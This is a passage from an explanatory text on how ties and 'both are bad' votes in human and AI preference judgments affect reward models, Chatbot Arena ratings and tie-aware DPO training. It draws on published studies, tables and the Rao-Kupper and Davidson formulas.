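Offering a tie doesn't determine what a developer does with it later. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on all three datasets and used half-vote coding, with the resulting share of the votes as the label. They then discarded every pair that came out at exactly 50%. A pair with four judgments could turn out like this:

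| Judgments | Share for A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for A, 1 for B | 75% | Kept |
| 2 for A, 2 ties | 75% | Kept |
| 1 for A, 3 ties | 62.5% | Kept |
| 2 for A, 2 for B | 50% | Discarded |
| 4 ties | 50% | Discarded |

A tie therefore counts only if another annotator breaks it. If all four annotators agree that two replies are equally good, the pair is dropped, even though their agreement is the best evidence of equality the dataset could contain. Christiano and colleagues would have kept the pair with a 50% label. The rule probably exists because each stored pair needs a "chosen" and a "rejected" reply, and a perfect tie has neither.

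The first two rows are also a problem because Fang and colleagues use these shares to teach reward models how much people disagree. Nobody in the second row prefers B, yet the pair looks as controversial as the first. To separate disagreement from quality, the researchers add a rough rating of each reply as low, medium or high, generated by other AI models. This helps distinguish two good replies from two bad ones, but it can't show which annotators called the pair a tie.

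They also compared these shares with simple majority labels, which count the winning reply as 100% preferred. The table below gives the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench, a test of reply pairs in which one reply is known to be better.

| Training data | Parameters in the model | Share as label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% |
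| MultiPref | 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 77.7% |

Neither method is consistently more accurate, but majority labels tended to make the models overconfident. For the largest model trained on MultiPref, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes rose from 0.58 to 0.90 with majority labels. This is to be expected, because a majority label records a narrow result as a certain one. But the experiment changed the treatment of ties and disagreements together, so most of the difference may come from split votes.

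PersonalLLM, a fourth dataset in the same experiments, uses votes from ten reward models instead of people. Each model scores both replies, and the reply with the higher score gets that model's vote. A tie means the model gave both replies the same score. These ties come closest to what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, because the scores are exact numbers, but they don't show what a person would have meant by "equal".

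When a dataset has no neutral answers, it is hard to tell how many of its recorded choices were toss-ups. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of toss-ups in five open datasets, some of which contain judgments by AI models. They scored every pair of replies with a separate reward model and checked whether the recorded winner scored higher. In four of the datasets, it did so only 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that some of the recorded choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical replies. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, which consists of computer code, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot.

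A reward model's rate of agreement with annotators sets an upper limit on the share of toss-ups. The model should agree with an arbitrary choice about half the time, so if it were always right about real winners, 75% agreement would mean that half the pairs were toss-ups. The true share must be lower, because reward models also make mistakes on pairs with a real winner.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset from the five, leaving out redundant pairs and pairs whose recorded winner looked doubtful. It was 30% smaller than the best of the originals, and models trained on it did better on important tests. Since they also selected for well-written prompts and useful tasks, the improvement can't be credited to removing the doubtful pairs alone.

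### Slight preferences that don't last three days

Asking the same person twice is a more direct way to find arbitrary choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with people who judged pairs of replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the person, and the other did not. Participants could rate either reply as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

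After removing incomplete pairs and people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 participants.

| Judgment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One reply much better | 291 | 35% |
| One reply slightly better | 382 | 47% |
| About the same | 148 | 18% |

The 18% is probably lower than it would be for ordinary pairs, because the researchers generated 100 pairs for each person and showed only the 15 in which the stored facts made the biggest difference.

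Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

| First judgment | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The 68% overstates how consistent people were, because strong preferences made up 61% of the repeated judgments but only 43% of the preferences in the full data. With the full data's proportions, the rate would be about 65%.

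People with a slight preference preferred the same reply again 58.6% of the time. Someone who answered at random and chose "about the same" 18% of the time would do so in only 41% of cases, not 50%, because switching to "about the same" counted as a change. Slight preferences therefore seem to contain some information. But with just 29 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, and even the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. A real difference would be unsurprising, though, since indecisive students were also much less consistent about headsets when they had to choose.

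In all 75 repeated judgments, the person had preferred one reply the first time. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who said "about the same" would have said so again, which would help separate settled indifference from a passing lack of interest.

Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 strong ones. It predicted people's choices correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model that simply judged the replies. But using only strong preferences excluded 65% of the judgments and left the ones that were easiest to predict. A reward model in use also has to score replies of nearly equal quality, and its accuracy on clear cases is a poor guide to how well it does that.

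A forced choice between two buttons would have made this decision impossible. The 148 people who answered "about the same" would have had to pick a reply, and the developer would have seen 821 preferences with no way to tell those 148 from the 291 strong ones or to know which to trust. If people picked the same reply again half the time in those cases, about 62% of all the forced answers would be the same in a second round.

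Collecting more data helps if people's choices vary at random, but not if they fall back on a habit, such as choosing the longer reply. Asking them to judge again wouldn't reveal the habit, because someone who always picks the longer reply would give the same answer both times.

Fang and colleagues' half-vote coding also ignores how strong a preference is. On MultiPref, "slightly better" and "clearly better" both count as a full vote, and only a tie counts as half. A small change of mind, from a tie to "slightly better", can move an annotator's vote from 50% to 100%. The original judgments still include the strength, so another developer could give slight preferences less weight or ask more people about those pairs.

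## Ties and "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena

Most language-model datasets that record ties give annotators a single button for them, but Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, has two neutral buttons. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site then reveals the models' names. The site, later renamed LMArena, describes "both are bad" as the option for responses that "aren't up to your standards".

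*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023, just after the site added "both are bad", to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of them and "both are bad" 17.0%, so more than a third of votes took no side.

The site treats "tie" and "both are bad" votes alike when a visitor continues the conversation after voting, which has been possible since May 2025. The conversation continues with two new models. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, if the visitor picked a winner, both new models see the winning answer as part of the conversation. After either neutral vote, each new model sees the earlier answer from its own side, so a visitor who rejected both answers still continues from them.

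### How a draw changes the ratings

The votes feed a leaderboard that ranks models much as chess ratings rank players. A win raises a model's rating and lowers its opponent's, and an unexpected win changes both ratings more. The usual way to handle a tie is to record both a win and a loss for each model, which amounts to half-vote coding. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) attributes this method to the paper that introduced Arena.

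A draw counts as half a win for each model, so it pulls unequal ratings together. On the Elo scale used in chess, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose a model with this lead gains 2 points for a win and loses 20 for a defeat. In a draw it loses 9 points, the average of +2 and −20, and it needs four or five wins to regain them. This penalty is harsh if the visitor only asked for the capital of France and both models answered correctly.

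Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether draws should be treated this way. They used three sets of Arena battles (text chats, web searches and questions about images), in which 30% to 40% of battles were draws. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In a second version, they still predicted draws but skipped the update after each one. In a third, they skipped the same number of updates at random, to check whether using fewer battles alone changed the accuracy of the predictions.

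| Rating system | Change in accuracy when skipping draws | Change when skipping random battles |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

These are relative changes, and the absolute ones are small. With Bradley-Terry ratings, accuracy on the web-search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Still, if a draw were good evidence that two models are equally strong, ignoring the third of battles that ended in draws should have made the predictions worse. Skipping draws even improved predictions of draws, at every cut-off the researchers tried for predicting one.

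Tang and colleagues think draws depend more on the prompt than on the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of battles would otherwise end in a draw, 48% would on the easiest prompts. The two effects may partly overlap, since a very easy prompt often has a single correct answer.

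Among 106,000 text battles, draws were about equally common at almost every difference between the two models' ratings. They were 4% to 11% rarer in the tenth of battles with the largest differences.

### Whether closely matched models tie more often

Lee found that pairs of closely matched models tied more often. Across pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the margin between the two models. The sample was small, with only 34 such Arena pairs in Lee's main analysis. The median pair tied in 11.4% of votes, but the median was 21.1% among pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of decisive votes.

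Lee compared whole pairs of models and Tang and colleagues counted single battles, but this difference doesn't seem to explain why their results conflict. Whether one battle ends in a tie depends a lot on the prompt and the voter, so a correlation calculated from single battles would be much weaker than −0.575. Averaging hundreds of votes removes most of this noise. Tang and colleagues compared the share of draws in large groups of battles, which also averages out the noise. If closely matched models had tied twice as often as the rest, the comparison should have revealed it.

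A better explanation is that few of Tang and colleagues' battles were badly mismatched. In Lee's median pair, the stronger model won 82% of decisive votes. In Chen and colleagues' much larger sample of Arena votes, it won only 67%, even after they left out pairs with nearly equal ratings. If evenly matched models tie in 21% of battles, the formula that Bıyık and colleagues used for "about equal" answers predicts ties in 19% of battles between models that split their decisive votes 67 to 33, and in 15% between models that split them 82 to 18. So even if every tie came from a difference too small to notice, Tang and colleagues would have seen only a slight trend over most of their battles.

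They also seem to have merged the two neutral buttons, since they describe a choice between left, right and draw, and 30% to 40% is too high for plain ties alone. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports 20.5% ties and 11.4% "both are bad" votes, or 31.9% together, in the single-turn part of an earlier release of web-search battles. Lee's lower rates suggest he counted only plain ties.

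Counting "tie" and "both are bad" votes together as draws weakens any link between draws and how closely matched two models are, because closely matched models can both be good or both be terrible. Suppose ties fall from 20% to 15% of votes as the gap between models grows, while "both are bad" votes stay at 17%. Ties alone fall by a quarter, but the combined draws fall only from 37% to 32%, or about a seventh.

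Merging the two buttons could also hide the effect of difficulty. A harder prompt should produce fewer ties between two correct answers but more pairs of bad answers, and these changes partly cancel out in the merged count. Chen and colleagues found "both are bad" in 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts, compared with 17.2% on English prompts overall. Plain ties may therefore be even more concentrated on very easy prompts than the ratio of 1.37 suggests. Counting the buttons separately in Tang and colleagues' data would show how much of the conflict comes from merging them.

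### Similar answers produce ties and clear winners

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found more draws between related models than between unrelated ones. Draws, counting both neutral buttons, made up 44% of votes between two versions of the same model, 43% between a larger and a smaller model of the same generation, and 35% between unrelated models. Related models also tend to be closer in strength, but they still had more draws in most comparisons between pairs that were about equally close. Equally strong models can write very different answers, and pairs that worded their answers more similarly also had more draws.

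When visitors did pick a winner between related models, they picked the better one more often than the ratings implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% expected from their results against other models. A plausible reason is that similar answers differ in only a few details, so most people agree on the winner if one of those details is a mistake, while the choice between very different answers depends more on taste.

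Counting each draw as half a win hides much of this pattern. Suppose the ratings imply that the newer version of a model should win 70% of the time. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that it actually wins 76% of the time when draws are dropped, but only 73% when they count as half a win, because related models draw often and those draws pull the result towards 50%. A company that tests a new version against the old one and sees mostly ties could conclude that it has hardly improved, even though the visitors who noticed a difference clearly preferred it.

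Bakshi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that gives draws their own probability. When they counted only plain ties as draws, the effect for versions of the same language model was about twice as large as when they also counted "both are bad" votes. For the other related language models, the effect hardly changed.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues studied the two neutral answers separately. They suspected that some complaints about AI models getting worse come from users whose standards have risen. To test this, they compared votes on the same pair of models over time, using the 1,260,967 votes between models whose versions had not changed, such as dated releases of GPT-4 and models with published weights.

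| Vote | Average share | Change per month, May 2023 to August 2024 | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

Only the changes in "both are bad" and in decisive votes are statistically significant. The pattern is also visible without a statistical model. Visitors judged fourteen of the pairs at least 50 times in each of two periods, one early and one late. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

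The ranking was less steady in the early months of the data, when the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9 points, but those months had few votes and few pairs. The evidence for a stable ranking comes from the seven months of data from 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes. Over that period, the stronger model's share changed by less than 2 points in either direction, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points.

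Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of a vote. The voter sees some level of quality in each answer and has a minimum she finds acceptable. If even the better answer falls short, she votes "both are bad". Otherwise she picks the better one. Suppose answer A has a quality of 6 and answer B has a quality of 4. A voter with a minimum of 5 votes for A, while one with a minimum of 7 votes "both are bad", even though A is better by 2 in both cases.

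Voters can also become pickier by reading more closely and noticing more mistakes, so the answers seem worse to them. We can't tell from the votes whether this happened or whether voters raised their threshold.

The model does not cover ties, and it is odd that they stayed flat. If two mediocre answers both have a quality of 6, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 should turn a tie into "both are bad". Most ties may come from easy prompts that both models answer well, as Tang and colleagues' results suggest. A higher threshold would then rarely affect them. Or some ties may have become "both are bad" while about as many wins became ties.

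### Whether the voters really changed

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the harsher votes. To check whether visitors had started asking harder questions, they accounted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, and the rise was still 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts it was 1.30. They also considered whether companies had changed how they ran a model without changing its version, for example by limiting the length of its answers. Among models whose answer length stayed stable, the rise was still 1.16 points a month. Changes to the website did not explain it either.

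Different people may have been voting in 2024, so the researchers followed 24,508 voters who had used the site over at least a month. Individual voters in this group became more likely to choose "both are bad", by 1.90 points a month. For the few who had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a wide margin of error. The site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" could be several people in the same household or office. This makes the evidence less exact, but it is hard to see why it would create a steady rise.

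Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models. Because this was their first vote, practice on the site can't explain the difference. They had presumably used better AI models elsewhere. However, voters did not become harsher right after a battle with a strong model, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience.

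Chen and colleagues can't show that better AI caused the change, since they don't know what else their voters had used. The average quality of models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over the period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily. The log also contains no prompts or answers, so they had to use labels and counts to describe them.

### Correcting for rising standards

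If everybody's standards rise together, a site can use unchanged models to measure the rise and subtract it. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 models. For each one, they estimated how much "both are bad" votes had risen each month among pairs without that model, then subtracted this rise from the votes on the model's own pairs.

Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on a model's pairs rises from 15% to 22% in five months, while the share on other unchanged pairs rises by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points leaves an increase of 1 point, so the model has probably not got worse. Without this correction, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month for the 18 models, and 17 of them seemed to have declined. With the correction, the average increase was 0.19 points a month, although three models still showed a significant increase.

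The correction matters because raw shares of "both are bad" votes can be very misleading. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% at the start of the period to 20.6% at the end, as if the models had not improved. A developer who pools "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from both years would be mixing two standards. Chen and colleagues point out that the change in standards doesn't always need correcting, because a company may want to know what satisfies people today.

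### What each button says about a model

A "both are bad" vote doesn't record which answer was better, but many of these voters probably had a preference. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes stayed at about two-thirds, so the lost votes must have divided in roughly the same way. When that happens, dropping neutral answers does not harm a ranking, but half-vote coding distorts it.

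Here is an invented example of 100 votes on an unchanged pair, before and after standards rise:

| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Tie | Both bad | Rating gap, neutral votes dropped | Rating gap, half-vote coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48 | 24 | 18 | 10 | 120 | 85 |
| After | 38 | 19 | 18 | 25 | 120 | 67 |

Half-vote coding makes the models look closer together, even though visitors who picked a winner preferred the stronger one two to one both times. Chen and colleagues used this coding for their ratings, which correlated almost perfectly with ratings based only on decisive votes. The order of the models therefore seems fairly reliable, but the size of the gaps between them is less so.

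"Both are bad" also carries information about absolute quality, which the Bradley-Terry formula leaves out. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the fourth button to put it back. They imagine a third, bad model with a score of 0, and calculate

P(both bad) = 1 / [1 + exp(sA) + exp(sB)]

where sA and sB are the two models' scores for the prompt. If both scores are −2, voters should reject both answers 79% of the time. If both are 0, the figure is 33%, and if both are 2, it is 6%. A high score therefore means that people tend to find the model's answers acceptable, and not only that they prefer them to other answers. (Plain ties depend on a separate number, which also varies by prompt, so the method allows for easy questions that nearly every model gets right.) But an unchanged model's score would fall as voters become pickier, so scores from different years would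 need the same kind of correction as the raw votes.

The two neutral buttons should therefore affect a rating differently. A tie is evidence that a voter saw little difference between two answers, often because the prompt was easy or the answers were alike. A "both are bad" vote is evidence about the answers' quality, judged against a standard that changes. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the four buttons with two questions, which answer is better and whether the answers are acceptable. A voter who rejects both answers could still say which was worse. But a voter who sees no difference would have to invent a preference, unless the first question also allowed a tie.

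### AI judges and ties

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human voters, and these models may not use ties as people do. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 single-turn battles from Arena's web-search data. People had voted "tie" or "both are bad" in 31.9% of the battles, but GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% ties. Even in the battles where people had taken no side, it called a tie only about 9% of the time.

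The instructions may be partly responsible. GPT-4.1 could answer "A", "B" or "Tie", but not "both are bad". It was instructed to call a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, and the prompt did not cover the case where both answers were bad. People voted "tie" for many other reasons.

GPT-4.1's reluctance to call ties also led to more outright disagreements with people. It preferred the answer that the voter had rejected in 1,102 battles, compared with 817 for an automatic method that counts the relevant facts in each answer and declares a tie when the scores are close. GPT-4.1 also agreed with voters' choices in more battles, because it took sides more often. When GPT-4.1 and the voter both took a side, they agreed 68% of the time, about the same as the fact-counting method's 70%.

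Results published since GPT-4.1's release in April 2025 show that AI judges don't always avoid ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models compared passages for their relevance to a search query and judged between 24% and more than 45% of the comparisons to be ties. One passage was more relevant than the other, so the models had missed a difference. They rarely preferred the worse passage, and they tied more often when the difference was harder to see.

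The format of the question can matter as much as the judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a judge scoring answers one at a time gave identical scores to 67% of pairs, mainly because it used only about 20 different values. When the researchers showed the judge both answers and asked which was better, it nearly always picked one.

Whether a high or low tie rate is good therefore depends on the pairs being judged. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests judges on pairs with a known correct verdict. Some pairs have the same content and differ only in how they display citations, so a tie means the judge ignored the display. In others, one answer is moderately better, so a tie means the judge missed a real difference. A judge that called ties on 4.25% of pairs would do well on the second kind and very badly on the first.

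## Training reward models on ties

The Bradley-Terry formula allows only two outcomes, so researchers usually drop ties or count each one as half a win for both sides. Statisticians developed formulas with a separate probability for ties more than fifty years ago, and AI researchers have recently begun to train language models with them. We can also use these formulas to calculate how much dropping or splitting ties distorts the reward gap between two responses.

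### Two formulas for a tie

Let a stand for exp(rA) and b for exp(rB), the exponentials of the two replies' scores. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a probability of a/(a + b). In 1967 Rao and Kupper proposed

P(A is better) = a / (a + θb)

The formula for B swaps a and b, and ties get the remaining probability. θ is at least 1, and a larger θ means more ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that Rao and Kupper imagined judges who can't detect small differences and declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold. The threshold equals the natural logarithm of θ, so this is the same formula that Bıyık and colleagues used for "about equal" answers to a robot.

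Davidson's formula, from 1970, is

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The probabilities for A and B have the same denominator, with a and b as their respective numerators. A larger ν means more ties, and a ν of 0 gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Davidson wanted the ratio of A votes to B votes to stay exactly a to b, however common ties are.

With θ = 2 or ν = 1, two equally good replies tie a third of the time. The formulas differ when one reply is better:

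| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 | 58%, 27%, 16% | 51%, 31%, 19% |
| 2 | 79%, 15%, 6% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 4 | 96%, 3%, 1% | 87%, 12%, 2% |

### When dropping ties does harm

Suppose people answer according to one of these formulas, but the developer fits the plain Bradley-Terry formula to their answers. With a true gap of 1 and Rao-Kupper ties, A gets 57.6% of the answers and B gets 15.5%. If the developer drops the ties, A leads B by 3.7 to 1, and the estimated gap is 1.31. If each tie counts as half a vote for A and half for B, A gets 71%, and the estimated gap is 0.90. The next table gives the same estimates for larger gaps and for Davidson ties.

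| True gap | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper, half-votes | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, half-votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 2.52 |

If ties arise as Davidson assumed, dropping them only shrinks the sample, while counting a tie as half a vote for each response makes every estimated gap between responses much too small. If ties arise because people can't perceive small differences, dropping them exaggerates the gaps, and counting them as half-votes is more accurate. A developer who doesn't know why people report ties therefore can't tell which method is safer.

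The two formulas predict different tie rates, and a developer with many votes on each pair could check these predictions. When the people who take a side split about 92 to 8, the Rao-Kupper formula with θ = 2 predicts 15% ties and Davidson's with ν = 1 predicts 21%. Most preference datasets have only a few judgments per pair, too few for this test.

A split ballot, which offers the middle option to only some respondents, can also test which formula fits. Davidson's formula fits Schuman and Presser's surveys, in which offering a middle answer left the balance between the sides unchanged. The Rao-Kupper formula better fits the kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues. With a θ of about 2.6, it reproduces the votes of the group that could flip a coin. If people without a coin follow whatever slight difference they perceive, it predicts that 81% of forced votes would go to the patient the majority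 favored. Davidson's formula predicts 89%, and the actual figure was 83%. This check is rough because it pools 15 pairs of patients.

### How hard a tie pulls

A tie narrows the reward gap in the tie-aware models, as it does with half-vote coding, but with a different force. These are the forces at a gap of 1, where a positive number widens the gap:

| Judgment | Half-vote coding | Rao-Kupper (θ = 2) | Davidson (ν = 1) |
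|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | +0.27 | +0.42 | +0.34 |
| Tie | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| B is better | −0.73 | −0.84 | −0.66 |

In the Rao-Kupper model, the gradient of a tie's log-likelihood with respect to reply A's score is the probability that B wins minus the probability that A wins. In Davidson's model it is half that difference. Both gradients are zero when the replies have equal scores, so a tie never separates them.

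A tie reduces the estimated gap more under Rao-Kupper than under half-vote coding, but a vote for A also increases it more. Across many judgments in the proportions that Rao and Kupper's formula predicts, these effects balance at the true gap of 1, compared with 0.90 under half-vote coding. A tie-aware model can learn that A is better from answers that include many ties, because it assigns some probability to ties even when A is better.

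### Correcting forced choices

Liu, Ge and Zhu derived the half-vote bias to show what goes wrong when annotators can't declare a tie. They assume that people follow the Rao-Kupper formula and pick at random when they would have declared a tie, so forced choices make every fitted gap too small, just as half-votes do. A true gap of 1 is fitted as 0.90 if θ is 2, 0.58 if θ is 5, and 0.36 if θ is 10. The fitted gap falls short of the true gap by at most the logarithm of (1 + θ²)/(2θ), which is 0.22 if θ is 2 and 0.96 if θ is 5.

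The assumption that undecided judges pick at random when forced to choose is questionable. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge who declares a tie still perceives a small difference. If she follows it when she has to choose, A gets 73% of the forced votes and the plain Bradley-Terry formula recovers the true gap of 1. The bias appears only if she ignores the difference and guesses. The undecided voters in the kidney study leaned towards the majority patients, so correcting their forced votes as if they had guessed would make the gaps too large.

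The paper also proposes removing the bias from existing data without ties by calculating the bias for each pair and subtracting it from the model's current gap before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. As described, this seems to increase the bias. The bias is negative when A is better, so subtracting it enlarges the gap used in the formula, and training converges while the model's own gap is still too small. For a true gap of 1 and a θ of 2, the model would learn a gap of about 0.80, compared with 0.90 without the correction.

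The method still raised a small model's accuracy on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data from 53% to 60%. But 53% is barely better than guessing, and the model had only 160 million parameters and trained for a single pass through the data. A larger model trained with the correction beat the same model trained without it in 54% to 56% of the comparisons that an AI judge decided. If the correction does change the gaps in the wrong direction, more accurate gaps can't explain these improvements.

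A simulation gives cleaner evidence for the tie-aware formula itself. Liu, Ge and Zhu specified a true reward function, generated answers from the Rao-Kupper formula, and trained one network with the ties kept and another with each tie replaced by a random pick. The network that learned from ties estimated the reward gaps more accurately, by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. This confirms the direction of the bias, but only on data that the formula generated.

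### Ties in direct preference optimisation

Most experiments with tie-aware models use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities serve as the scores. A reply's score depends on how much likelier the model has become to write it since training began:

score = β × log(current probability / starting probability)

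The full formula has another term, which cancels out because it is the same for both replies. Suppose training has doubled the probability of reply A and halved that of reply B. With a β of 0.1, the reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices more probable.

Developers usually run DPO only on pairs with a clear winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether this is necessary, using translation from Chinese and French into English and summaries of Reddit posts. For each source sentence, a language model wrote 32 translations, and an automatic metric called BLEURT scored them against a human translation. The best and worst versions formed a pair with a clear winner. The two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the translation pairs were ties. For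 the summaries, the researchers trained a model with DPO, then for each post treated the pair with the smallest reward gap as a tie.

Ordinary DPO performed worse when the training data included ties. It treated the version with the slightly higher score in each tie as the winner. DPO with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula did not have this drop in performance. It performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on pairs with a clear winner, and the language model stayed closer to its starting point.

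The tie-aware versions were also better at recognising ties in new translations. The table shows results for a β of 0.1, with half the test pairs clear and half tied. To classify a pair, the researchers put its reward gap into the Rao-Kupper formula with a θ of 3 and took the most probable answer.

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Typical spread of gaps on tied pairs |
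|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | ±13.2 |
| DPO, with ties | 72% | 62% | ±4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, with ties | 75% | 72% | ±1.3 |

When the model was trained only on clear pairs, its average gap on tied pairs was close to zero (0.7), but the individual gaps were very large. A gap of 13 means that the model gives one translation a nearly 100% probability of being better, even though the metric scored the two almost the same. With ties dropped, the training data had no examples of pairs that should get a small gap.

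No person labeled any of these pairs as ties. With 32 translations there are 496 possible pairs, so the closest pair will usually have nearly identical BLEURT scores, but a reader might still prefer one translation. The 2025 version of the paper adds that the tie-aware methods outperformed DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

### Gains that don't come from the ties

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also puts the Rao-Kupper formula into DPO. Its ties come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated replies for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Two replies with the same weighted total count as a tie. For example, two short accounts of the choreographer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, although only one ended with "Confidence: 95%". A widely used version of the dataset lists the reply with the confidence statement as preferred.

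Two replies can also have equal totals when one is more truthful and the other more helpful, even though a person would feel torn between them. TODO would then train the model to score them equally, as if they were interchangeable.

The researchers trained two language models on 20,000 pairs each, replacing up to 30% of the clear pairs with ties. The table shows results on MT Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 Turbo graded out of 10.

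| Share of ties | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. But for Mistral, its advantage was largest when the data had no ties, and both methods got worse as ties replaced clear pairs. The advantage without ties must come from TODO's formula for a win, which subtracts 0.5 from the reward gap before calculating the probability, so training keeps widening the gap on clear pairs for longer. Only the Llama results suggest that the ties themselves helped, with the best score at 20% ties.

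In one experiment, Guo and colleagues used ties that people had declared. They trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with and without ties, and tested how often it predicted the winner of new pairs. With 17% ties in the data, TODO's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. We would expect this if human ties carry useful information that DPO can't use. But the differences are small and could be due to chance unless the test set was much larger than the 1,500 pairs used for UltraFeedback. On MT Bench, both methods improved when the Arena data included ties.

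Liu, Ge and Zhu had no ties labelled by humans, which they call the main limitation of their paper. Instead, they asked two language models whether the replies in each pair in Anthropic's dataset were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. Even Qwen2's ties make up only about 2% of the pairs, far below the share of ties in human votes on Arena. The fourfold difference between the models shows how much AI-labelled ties depend on the labeller.

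They then compared ordinary DPO with a tie-aware version on training sets with different shares of these ties. The tie-aware version did best against DPO when every pair was a tie. This isn't strong support for learning from ties, because training on ties alone should leave the language model unchanged. Every reply has a score of 0 before training begins, so all gaps are already zero. DPO, however, learned from the arbitrary winners recorded in the original data. The result therefore suggests that a model does better with no training than with forced choices between equally good replies, which is a useful argument against forced choice that doesn't depend on the tie-aware formula.

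### The case for half-votes

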